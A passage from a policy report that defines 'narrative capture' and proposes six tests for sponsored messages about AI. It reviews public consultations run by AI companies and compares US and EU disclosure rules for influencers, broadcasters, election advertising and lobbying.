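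Officials can also favour an industry without wanting anything from it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes this as "cultural capture" and argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or move in the same social circles. In 2010, staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he thought worked for the agency. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator they worked for.

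Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions have too many possible causes, and that data are hard to find on things like how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. The term also has no settled definition. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten mechanisms for it.

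Other writers have applied the idea of capture beyond regulators. *Corporate 'capture strategies' impacting human and ecosystem* (2025) includes influence on individuals and organisations as well as governments. Birhane and colleagues call corporate capture in AI "poorly defined and understudied" and use the phrase "narrative capture" without defining it.

Narrative capture has no settled definition. This report proposes defining it as a state in which an interested party's control over the stories available to a public or its officials narrows what they can consider or contest.

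Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a small town. The council could approve it, approve it with conditions, postpone the decision or refuse. But the company owns the local newspaper, paid for the only economic study and supplied the speakers for the public meeting, and the council ends up debating only how many jobs to ask for. This is narrative capture even if every figure in the study is correct. If the councillors had heard serious arguments for all four options and then approved the data centre, the company would simply have persuaded them.

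Carpenter and Moss's standards of proof apply here with some changes. An accuser needs a baseline, such as the options that councils elsewhere discussed when facing similar proposals. They must then show that some of those options dropped out of the debate and that the company's control helped to remove them. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition, the one used here doesn't require intent, though intent matters for deciding how much to blame the funder. A funder that only pays for research it finds interesting may narrow a debate by accident, and the public still misses those options.

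Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if not. Similarly, a town may still be better informed with one biased study than with none.

### Lying, advertising and manipulation

The company in the example could narrow the council's debate without saying anything it believes is false, and a lie that everyone can check and answer may not narrow the debate at all. Advertising is paid persuasion, but most of it leaves rival views easy to find.

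Persuasion gives people reasons or incentives that they can weigh, whereas manipulation gets around their judgement, often by exploiting a weakness without their knowledge. An advertiser might work out which people are lonely and show them videos of affectionate chatbots late at night. That is manipulative even if the same people see plenty of criticism of chatbots during the day. A lobbyist who gives officials only sound arguments isn't manipulating them, but may contribute to capture if nobody on the other side can afford to lobby them. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and a blatant guilt trip is one of the disputed cases.

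### Standards for public participation

In 2000, Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for evaluating public consultations. Five help participants accept a consultation as fair: the participants should represent the affected public, the organisers should be independent, involvement should start early, the results should influence policy, and outsiders should be able to see how the process works. The other four concern how well the consultation runs: participants need adequate resources, a clearly defined task and a structured way to reach decisions, and the consultation should be worth its cost.

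Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, applied eight of the nine criteria, leaving out cost, to GM Nation?, the British government's 2003 debate about genetically modified crops. About 1,000 people attended its six main meetings. Anyone could come, but those who did were probably not representative of the public, since people with strong views had the most reason to attend. Participants received booklets with arguments on both sides but had no time to read them before the discussion began.

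Most people who took part in the debate opposed the crops, but in March 2004 the government conditionally approved one type of modified maize. A government can listen to people and still decide against them, so it is hard to judge their influence from the outcome alone.

Rowe and colleagues also warn that there is little evidence that public engagement brings the benefits its supporters expect, such as better decisions and more trust. Organisers often treat holding the event as success in itself.

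### Six tests

Rowe and Frewer's criteria suit events with participants, while a film or a talk show has only an audience. These six questions can be asked about either:

1. *Is the sponsor named?* People who don't know who paid for a message can't allow for the payer's interests or ask the payer for evidence.
2. *Who controls the content?* A sponsor that gives its name may still be able to rewrite the work, delay it or cancel it. Contracts, briefs and publication rights are the best evidence.
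3. *Is the range of outcomes open?* A consultation about where to put a data centre's car park can't conclude that nobody should build the data centre. This is the reason for Rowe and Frewer's rule about early involvement, which should begin as soon as a decision depends on people's values.
4. *Can critics answer with similar reach?* People can only consider the stories that reach them. Critics don't need equal time or money, but they do need a realistic chance of reaching much of the same audience.
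5. *Does the message match what the sponsor says privately?* The tobacco and oil archives are the reason for this test. A mismatch is also the only one of these failings that directly suggests the sponsor doubts its own message.
6. *Can the public's response change a decision?* This is Rowe and Frewer's criterion of influence. For a film the answer is nearly always no, which is only a fault if the sponsor presents the film as a way of consulting people.

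Public engagement can be legitimate without being balanced. A sponsor comes closest to narrative capture when it controls the content, has settled the conclusion in advance, and reaches people whom its critics can't. Hidden funding makes these conditions harder to detect, but capture can also happen when the funding is disclosed.

### How AI companies consult the public

Meta held the best documented of these consultations in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. The polling firm YouGov recruited them and a control group of 1,108 people who answered the surveys but didn't join the discussions. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the event, and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials.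 Participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups moderated by software and questioned panels of experts who disagreed.

The discussions did change some opinions. The researchers compared participants with the control group on 36 questions in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. In three of the countries, participants turned against letting chatbots use someone's past conversations without telling them, but became more willing to allow it if users knew about it and could delete their history. The shift against undisclosed use was inconvenient for a company that makes its money from personalised advertising.

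Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, and by four to five points in Brazil and Germany. The comparison with the control group covers the proposals but not this question, so the discussions may not have caused the whole rise. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that the industry could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology through advertising. That idea came from a commentator, not Meta, but it shows how an event that collects opinions can also make them more favorable to AI.

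Meta chose the countries, and the proposals covered how chatbots should behave rather than whether companies should release them. According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), the purpose was to gather public feedback to "complement the input we receive from experts", which doesn't commit the company to using that feedback in any particular way.

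Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024. *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, published by the lab, says the forum was about AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. In November 2025 Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for a third forum, with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk work but were cautious about medical and financial tasks, and that they were more open to independent agents if users had to give final approval. The page doesn't name any product or policy that any of the six companies changed as a result.

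Stanford's method also allows debate about regulation itself, so it doesn't explain the narrow agenda. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law.

OpenAI paid outside teams to design consultations. Its Democratic Inputs programme, announced in May 2023, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried methods such as large online discussions and interviews that drew out people's values. OpenAI made clear that the results wouldn't bind the company. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* quotes OpenAI describing the work as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation.

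In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build public input into its models. In August 2025 it published the results of a study that asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge different AI answers. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two disagreed. The participants had real influence, although OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

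Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution", a set of written principles for the model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on one another's suggestions. Tech Policy Press describes this experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, as an attempt to capture the public's collective wisdom and values. The organisers used Polis, an online platform that groups people who vote alike, to see which statements had support across groups. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

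The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's principles and performed about as well in other tests.

That model was only for research, but in March 2024 Anthropic added one of the project's principles, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was a small change, but outsiders can trace it from the public's suggestions to a product that millions of people used. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with feedback from outside experts. The company didn't put it to a similar public vote.

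The nonprofit has since run international surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry, and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". The organisation has a reason to emphasise its own influence, and the quoted phrase doesn't identify any decision that the findings changed.

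### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means using a consultation to make a decision look democratic when the participants had little power over it. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this in a 2020 paper on machine learning. They pointed out that people already "participate" in AI when they label data or correct a system's mistakes, usually without any say in what companies do with their work.

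Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser, made the same complaint in 1969, when she ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. She put consultation on the fourth rung and called it a form of tokenism, because people could speak but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. By this standard, all three companies' projects were consultations. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) contains the best questions to ask about them. It reviews the purpose, design and outcome of projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

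A company can reasonably refuse to be bound by participants' recommendations, because about 1,500 people in four countries have no mandate to set rules for everyone who uses a chatbot, and some of their ideas may be impractical or unsafe. But it could say in advance which decision is open, then answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. Governments have gone further. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee considered its report, the government called a referendum, and in 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

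The accusation of participation-washing would be strongest if a company used its consultation to argue against a law, on the grounds that the public already had a voice. OpenAI promised that its grants would not replace regulation, and critics could cite that promise if the company made such an argument.

### Five cases

The table applies the six tests to four cases of paid or industry-related communication and one of the consultations. The philanthropic example is the Future of Life Institute's funding for online creators who make videos about AI.

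| Test | Future Vision XPRIZE | TBPN | The Wire by Acutus | Meta's 2023 forum | The institute's creator videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the sponsor named?** | Yes, but not what each paid | Yes | No | Yes | To viewers, only if the video names the institute |
| **Who controls the content?** | Filmmakers, within the brief | The hosts, under an unpublished agreement | Unknown | Stanford, working with Meta | Creators whom the institute chooses to fund |
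| **Is the range of outcomes open?** | No, the brief asked for hope | Officially yes | No sign of it | Yes, but only about chatbots' behaviour | No, the aim is to raise concern |
| **Can critics answer with similar reach?** | Yes, gloomy films are far better known | Partly, as few shows reach the same executives | Yes, hardly anyone shared its articles | Yes, participants heard from opposing experts | Yes, the industry has more money |
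| **Does it match private statements?** | No known conflict | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No known conflict |
| **Can the response change a decision?** | No | No | No | Only if Meta chooses | Not directly |

The Wire by Acutus had the worst disclosure, but hardly anyone linked to it on X, so it could not have narrowed a national debate. TBPN, by contrast, is well known to be owned by OpenAI and reaches people with unusual influence over AI, so the terms of the unpublished agreement matter more than another disclosure label would. The XPRIZE and the institute's videos have a similar weakness, since both funders chose the mood before filming began.

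None of the five amounts to narrative capture by itself. Showing capture would require evidence that some option had disappeared from public or official debate. A single film prize or website is unlikely to cause that, but several sponsors pushing in the same direction might.

Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake, because a hidden sponsor with no audience may be less dangerous than a named sponsor with no rivals. People will also disagree about the answers. Birhane and colleagues had two researchers independently look for 27 mechanisms of capture in each of 100 news articles. The two researchers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, and settled their differences by discussion. Anyone who applies the six tests should therefore publish the evidence behind each answer.

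### A true message with a hidden sponsor

Suppose a technology company secretly pays five local groups to tell a town that a planned data centre would use less water than the town's golf course. The claim is correct, and opponents can reply in the newspaper that printed it. This isn't narrative capture, but the residents still have good reason to feel cheated, because the company hid its payments to the groups.

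They would probably treat the five groups as five separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a resident is undecided about the claim, and each group, if it checked for itself, would endorse a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One endorsement then makes the claim four times as likely to be true as false. Five independent endorsements would raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the resident could be 99.9% sure. But if all five groups are repeating one company's figure, the sponsor has made a true claim look much better supported than it is, because the resident has only one endorsement and can be at most 80% sure if the company is as reliable as the groups.

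Concealment also kept the residents from asking useful questions. If they had known who paid, someone might have asked why the company wanted to talk about water when the neighbours were worried about electricity.

### A disclosed campaign that outspends everyone

In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors instead of employees. Their opponents, mostly trade unions, spent about $20 million. The companies' advertisements named their main funders. Uber also put campaign messages in its own app, where the unions could not reply. The measure passed with about 59% of the vote.

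Disclosure didn't give the unions similar reach. But every voter received an official guide with arguments from both sides, the press covered the dispute heavily, and the public made the final decision. Voters could still consider the case against the measure, so the campaign was lopsided but not clearly narrative capture. The judgment might be different for an obscure technical rule, where a company's messages could be the only ones most people saw.

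Spending alone is also a poor measure of reach. In November 2026 Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive race on which the group had spent most, and an alarming news story can reach millions of people at no cost to the group it helps. The test is whether people affected by a decision could find a competent case against it while it could still be changed.

### Motives, interests and expertise

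One valid objection to the tests is that a sponsor's motive doesn't make its claim false. A company that sells smoke alarms has a financial reason to say that house fires kill people, but the claim is still true. The tests mostly measure how well an audience can check a claim, and whether the claim is true has to be judged on the evidence. Private statements are a partial exception, since a sponsor's own doubts can be evidence against its public claims.

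Every speaker has interests. Academics want grants, charities want donations and journalists want readers, so if any interest disqualified a speaker, nobody could talk about AI. But speakers differ greatly in how much they can control what others hear. For example, a professor with a favourite theory can't buy a talk show that criticises it. The tests therefore focus on control and reach, which vary much more between speakers than purity of motive does.

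The most serious worry is that the tests could silence the people who know most. An engineer who leaks evidence of danger from inside an AI company may need to stay anonymous, and would then fail the disclosure test. Staff who speak openly often can't publish the internal documents that would show whether their employer is consistent. A rich company can pay for a representative sample, a university partner and a well-designed report, all of which a small charity with a sound argument may lack.

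For this reason, the tests should affect how much weight people give a message, not whether anyone may publish it. Anonymity should be judged case by case. A whistleblower may risk their livelihood by being named, and a journalist can confirm their job and check for secret payments without publishing their name. A company that hides its payments to a front group faces no comparable risk. Experts with a stake should be able to speak, and independent researchers should be able to examine their data.

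### The symmetry check

People tend to notice unfair methods when they dislike the message. A simple check is to imagine the campaign with the opposite message but the same money, labels, control and audience. If their verdict changes, they should be able to name a relevant difference other than tone.

If an anonymous website used invented reporters to publish frightening stories about AI and get quotes from professors who thought they were talking to journalists, it would deserve the same criticism as The Wire by Acutus. Likewise, a film prize that accepted only stories of human extinction would be no more open than one that accepted only hopeful futures, even if its donors sincerely wanted to save lives.

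The check can also reveal gaps in research. Birhane and colleagues' list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but has no separate entry for exaggerating them, although it does include promoting AI's capabilities without evidence, which would cover some alarming claims. The omission is understandable because they study influence by industry and governments, but someone who used the list to judge the whole debate would find some kinds of distortion more easily than others. Carpenter and Moss accept that labour unions and activists could also capture a regulator, and Kwak notes that some critics accuse environmental groups of capturing the US Environmental Protection Agency.

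Judging companies and charities by the same standards can still lead to different verdicts. OpenAI's ownership of TBPN gives it more control than a donor to journalism usually has, and that control would matter just as much if the show were full of warnings. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could also show them a message overnight, while a charity would have to pay for that reach, whether its message was hopeful or frightening.

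## Which disclosure and funding rules cover sponsored narratives?

Disclosure laws mostly deal with the simplest of the six tests, whether the sponsor gives its name. The United States has separate rules for advertising, broadcasting, elections and lobbying. A message about AI can fall outside all of them, because it may sell no product, mention no candidate and appear only online. The European Union's law on political advertising is broader, but the largest platforms responded by refusing to carry the ads it covers.

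### Advertising and broadcasting

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain when people who recommend a product must reveal a connection with the seller, such as a payment, a job or free goods. They must disclose it if it might affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation and "a significant minority" of the audience doesn't expect it. The disclosure has to be "difficult to miss", so a line on an influencer's profile page isn't enough. Agencies that hire influencers can also be liable.

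The guides define "product" to include a company or a whole industry, so paid praise for American AI could count as an endorsement. But the FTC has no jurisdiction over political advertising, as the consumer watchdog Truth in Advertising points out, and it has only limited power over nonprofits. Endorsers also do not have to give the complete details of their connection to the sponsor, so the audience may learn that an endorser was paid without learning how much or who wrote the script.

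US radio stations have had to name their sponsors since 1927. *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements* (2021), the current rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires a station that accepts anything of value for transmitting material to announce that the material was paid for and by whom. The requirements are stricter for programmes about politics or controversial issues. If someone supplies such a programme free of charge to get it on the air, the station must announce that too. If an organisation sponsors the programme, the station must also keep a list of the organisation's executives or directors, according to a 2025 FCC summary.

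Disclosure rules are stricter when the sponsor is a foreign government. An FCC order in the Federal Register (2021) requires stations that lease airtime to a foreign government to name the sponsor and the country. Broadcast Law Blog's *Payola and Sponsorship Identification* reports that a new way of checking who is buying airtime took effect on June 7, 2026. The FCC has paused the extension of these checks to issue advertisements, except where a station actually knows that a foreign government supplied the ad.

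An American nonprofit that buys a television advertisement about AI must tell viewers its name, but stations seldom name its donors. The broadcasting rules don't apply to podcasts, YouTube or social media.

### Elections and paid influencers

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires many election advertisements to carry a disclaimer stating who paid for them. In December 2022, it clarified how this requirement applies to advertisements placed for a fee on another person's website or app, according to the FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022). An earlier draft had covered messages "placed or promoted" for a fee, but the FEC removed "or promoted". As a result, the rule would no longer cover payments to social media users, according to Axios' *FEC scales back digital ad transparency rule after backlash* (2022).

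The FEC later put "promoted" back, but its *Technological Modernization* (2024), which took effect that March, exempts people who accept money to create or share political content. As Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) explained, a sponsor needs a disclaimer when it pays a platform to show an influencer's post more widely, but not when it pays the influencer to post it.

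This exemption dates from 2006, when the FEC was thinking about bloggers and assumed that campaigns' spending reports would reveal the payments. They often don't, and Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) gives an example. In the 2024 election, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency, which doesn't appear to list the influencers it works with, so a voter who read the report couldn't connect the money with any particular post.

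Viewers may also learn little from a disclaimer that names the sponsor. Google's advertising archive lists "Think Big" as the source of the advertisement for Ben McAdams that Koltai found. A viewer would have to look up Think Big to discover its connection to AI.

### Lobbying and secret donors

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations with their own lobbyists to register and report their lobbying spending once it passes $16,000 a quarter. The Act covers direct contact with members of Congress, senior officials and their staff, as well as preparation for that contact. Organisations generally don't have to report what they spend on persuading the public to contact Congress. In 2007, the Senate voted 55–43 to remove a provision that would have required them to report this spending.

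Build American AI might have to report the expense if it paid a lobbyist to call a senator's office, but it doesn't have to report what it paid for advertisements that led thousands of people to call the same office. Some states are stricter. Washington State, for example, requires the sponsors of such campaigns to register and disclose their spending.

Dark-money groups such as Build American AI file annual tax returns that show their total income, spending and grants, but since 2020 most haven't had to name their donors even to the tax authorities. Groups that warn about AI also benefit from this secrecy. Transformer noted that Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

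Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. The true figure could be higher, because outsiders can count only the dark-money gifts that have become public.

### The European regulation

The EU's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, defines political advertising more broadly than American election law does. It covers paid messages designed to influence a law or regulation as well as an election. A paid video urging Europeans to oppose part of the AI Act would probably count, even if it mentioned no candidate.

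Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also name the election or law concerned and show whether the sponsor targeted particular people. A longer notice gives the amount spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside or outside the EU. The notice doesn't have to list a nonprofit's donors. Violations can cost a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

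Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025 with a ban that also covered social issues. Google objected that the EU's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to so many advertisements, and Meta complained of complexity and legal uncertainty. Both companies sell AI and so had an interest in debates about AI law, but their bans applied to advertisements from the industry as well as from its critics.

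The regulation was meant to show Europeans who was paying to influence them, but the paid messages largely disappeared from the two biggest advertising platforms. Politicians and campaigners can still post without paying for wider distribution. This favours people who already have large audiences and gives sponsors a reason to pay influencers. The regulation covers paid influencers too, but a platform can't easily detect a payment it didn't handle.

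### A paid influencer praises American AI

When a creator makes a video about AI, her duties under US federal law depend on who pays her and what she talks about.

| Who pays, and for what | Federal duty | What viewers may still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company, for praise of its chatbot | She must clearly reveal the connection | Her fee, and who wrote the script |
| A nonprofit, for praise of American AI | Uncertain, because the message promotes an industry but may count as political | Who funds the nonprofit |
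| A nonprofit, for asking followers to call Congress about AI laws | Probably none | That anyone paid |
| A super PAC, for supporting a candidate on her own account | No disclaimer on the post, though the super PAC must report its spending | That anyone paid, since the report may name only an agency |
| A super PAC, which also pays Instagram to show that post more widely | A disclaimer naming the super PAC | Who funds the super PAC, unless they look it up |

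Build American AI's first influencer videos, about family routines and productivity, resemble the second example. *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception*, a law review article, describes the gap as a division of influencers into "Consumer and Political", each with its own regulator and rules. A video about how American AI helps a mother plan dinner has features of both. Her agency could argue that the video was political speech and outside the FTC's jurisdiction, and the FEC would have no reason to intervene because the video doesn't mention an election.

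Some creators label their posts anyway. Only one post in Model Republic's investigation named Build American AI. Its viewers learned more than most, but they would still have needed to know who funded the group.

In Europe, the request to call legislators would need a political label. The dinner video would need one only if the sponsor had designed it to influence a law. The best evidence of that intent would be the agency's brief, which viewers don't see.

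### A company-funded short film

*Sweetwater*, the Google-funded film about a man who meets an AI version of his dead mother, doesn't promote a Google product. The FTC's guide to native advertising gives a similar example, in which a running shoe company pays a fitness magazine for an article about beautiful holiday destinations. The article needs no advertising label because it doesn't promote the company's shoes. But the article carries the company's name and logo, so the example doesn't show whether a sponsor could leave them out.

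Even if the film promotes AI as an industry, which the endorsement guides treat as a product, it is an endorsement only if it looks like the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. An obviously fictional conversation between two shoppers, for example, isn't an endorsement under the guides. If Google's products did appear in a film, the company still might not have to disclose that. The FTC doesn't require disclosure when a company pays to put sunglasses or a drink into a video game without making any factual claim about them, because players are unlikely to care whether the designer or the advertiser chose the brand.

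The broadcasting rules do not cover festivals or streaming services. If Google paid a television station to show the film, the station would have to name Google. If Google supplied the film free, the station's duty to do so could depend on whether the film, a family drama about an AI ghost, counts as discussion of a controversial issue. An older edition of the rules from the FCC (2013) waives one of the required announcements for feature-length films originally made mainly for cinemas.

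European law is stricter about sponsored programmes on television and on-demand services. These services must tell viewers when a programme is sponsored, and the sponsor may not interfere with the service's editorial independence. Viewers would still not learn what Google had asked for. Its preference for stories that "were not doomsday tales" became public because the screenwriter mentioned it to a reporter. No rule would have made Google disclose its brief, the film's budget or any right to approve the script.

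### A talk show owned by an AI company

TBPN streams online, so the broadcasting rules don't require OpenAI to announce its ownership. The FTC's guides do apply if a host recommends an OpenAI product. In one of their examples, an employee of a robot manufacturer who praises its new robot on a discussion board has to disclose the job. In another, a tennis player with a paid contract praises an eye clinic on a talk show, and the guides reject a notice in the closing credits as too easy to miss. Regular viewers of TBPN probably know who owns it, but people who see a one-minute clip on X may not, so the clip might need its own disclosure.

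Under the guides, a paid negative statement about a competitor's product is not an endorsement, though it can still be illegal if it deceives people. A host's sincere low opinion of Claude probably wouldn't count as deceptive. The rules are even less likely to cover omissions, because a critic whom the hosts never invite hasn't endorsed anything.

The hosts could also argue against an AI bill or a candidate with little risk of breaking election law, which exempts news and commentary unless a party, political committee or candidate controls the outlet. OpenAI is none of these. The exemption also protects newspapers owned by large companies, and if a government could regulate TBPN's opinions as campaign spending, it could regulate those newspapers' opinions too.

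The European Media Freedom Act, which took full effect in August 2025, comes closest to covering a show like TBPN. It requires media companies to publish the names of owners who can influence them, and it requires news outlets to take steps to protect editorial decisions and disclose conflicts of interest. But viewers of a European version of TBPN still wouldn't necessarily get to read the contract between the hosts and the owner.

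### The Health Effects Institute

Some funding arrangements try to reduce a sponsor's influence as well as disclose it. One of the best known is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of vehicles and engines set it up in 1980, after years of arguing over each other's research. The agency has typically paid about half of the institute's core budget, and the companies together have paid the rest.

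The sponsors can suggest subjects, but they don't choose the studies. A committee of outside scientists invites proposals and selects the best, and researchers at universities and other institutions do the work. Another committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, then reviews the results and writes a commentary on their strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit the sponsors.

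Its most famous project, a reanalysis of Harvard's Six Cities study, tested this independence. The 1993 study found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. When the government used the study to justify stricter limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which picked an independent team to reanalyse them. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, although the vehicle makers who helped fund the institute might have preferred a different result.

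Having many funders makes it harder for any one of them to threaten an institute. If the government paid half the budget and 20 companies split the rest equally, the institute would lose 2.5% of its budget when one company left. With five AI companies instead of 20, it would lose 10%. A research centre funded entirely by one company would lose everything. The funders could still act together, and a government that wanted faster AI development might not offset the companies' influence.

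In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried a smaller version of this arrangement when they and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research. Pooling the money makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but the fund had no government contribution equivalent to the Environmental Protection Agency's half.

The institute's model suits questions with measurable answers, such as how a policy affects employment or how often AI models deceive people in tests. It suits films less well, because nobody can test a script's mood by reanalysing it. A film fund could copy part of the model by letting an independent jury write the brief, choose the projects and guarantee their release. Separating the funder from the work does not remove the need for disclosure. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company picks the subject of a study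 and pays much of its cost, but an outside organisation designs and carries it out. An advertisement that cites the results must still reveal the company's payment.

### Independence inside an owning company

TBPN's guarantee of editorial independence works differently because OpenAI owns and pays for the show and can replace its managers. The Wall Street Journal had stronger protection. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought the newspaper's parent company in 2007, the agreement required the owner to get approval from a new five-member committee before appointing or removing the top editors.

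The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure a few months later. The committee learned of his resignation only after he had agreed to it. It complained that News Corporation should have consulted it earlier, but Brauchli didn't return. An owner can get around a veto on dismissals by persuading an editor to leave.

OpenAI hasn't named anyone with even that much power over TBPN. It could strengthen its promise by publishing the agreement, giving an outside body the right to hear complaints, and guaranteeing the hosts several years' pay if they left over interference. These changes would make pressure more expensive and more visible, but OpenAI could still apply it because it would still set the budget.

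### Free speech, small groups and ignored labels

The US Supreme Court has upheld some disclosure requirements and struck down others. In 1995 it sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *Citizens United* (2010), which let companies spend without limit on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election advertisements. In 2021 the Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors. California had promised to keep the names confidential but had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 donor forms online.

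Under these decisions, a rule requiring a well-funded group to put its name on a paid post seems easier to defend than one requiring every nonprofit that takes a position on AI to publish its donors. McIntyre was spending her own money to express her own views. An influencer paid thousands of dollars to read an agency's script has less need for anonymity, but some donors to unpopular causes have good reason to fear harassment.

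Definitions are another difficulty. The Institute for Free Speech's *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* criticized a different proposal for leaving "political matter" undefined, arguing that speakers will keep quiet if they have to guess what a rule covers. A special rule for "messages about AI" could have the same problem, since it might cover a teacher's video about ChatGPT. A rule based on payment would be clearer, because people usually know whether someone has paid them.

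According to Axios, Brad Smith, a former FEC chairman who founded the same institute, asked in 2022 how speakers who couldn't afford lawyers were supposed to follow an unclear draft. A spending threshold would partly address this concern. It could exempt a residents' group that spends $300 on advertisements against a data centre but still cover a $10 million national campaign. The threshold would have to apply to the whole campaign, or a sponsor could avoid it by dividing its money among hundreds of small payments to influencers.

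The evidence that most readers overlook labels on native advertising is a good reason to improve the labels. The FCC already requires the sponsor's name in television advertisements about candidates to fill at least 4% of the screen's height and stay visible for at least four seconds. Disclosure can also be useful when audiences ignore it, if the information goes into a public archive. The publication Transformer used such archives to investigate Build American AI's "grassroots" list.

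### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

No prominent American proposal of these two years singles out paid messages about AI policy. Most proposals that mention AI and political advertising concern the use of AI to make advertisements. One example is the rule the FCC proposed in 2024, which the Institute for Free Speech opposed. It would have required broadcasters to announce when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. A video praising AI companies would have needed no announcement if it contained no such content.

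Campaign Legal Center's October 2025 petition would do more about influencers, since it asks the FEC to require disclaimers on political posts they are paid to create or share. Commissioners Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard made a similar argument when the FEC adopted the exemption. In a joint statement, they objected to the lack of transparency rather than the growth of paid posts. A Republican commissioner called the exemption "a win for free speech on the internet", according to Axios. Granting the petition would close the gap for super PACs that support candidates, but it wouldn't cover most of Build American AI's videos, because election law doesn't generally apply to a nonprofit's messages about issues.

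States are acting separately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that no federal regulation required influencers to disclose payments for political support, and described one who had received $21,500 from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California. California does require such disclosure. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reported that the state's campaign regulator investigated posts in which influencers had not disclosed payments from Steyer's campaign, but closed the case without fines. *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (Austin, 2026) described a proposal to fine creators who break the rule, and similar debates in other states. These rules mainly concern candidates and ballot measures, so they would also not cover general praise for AI.

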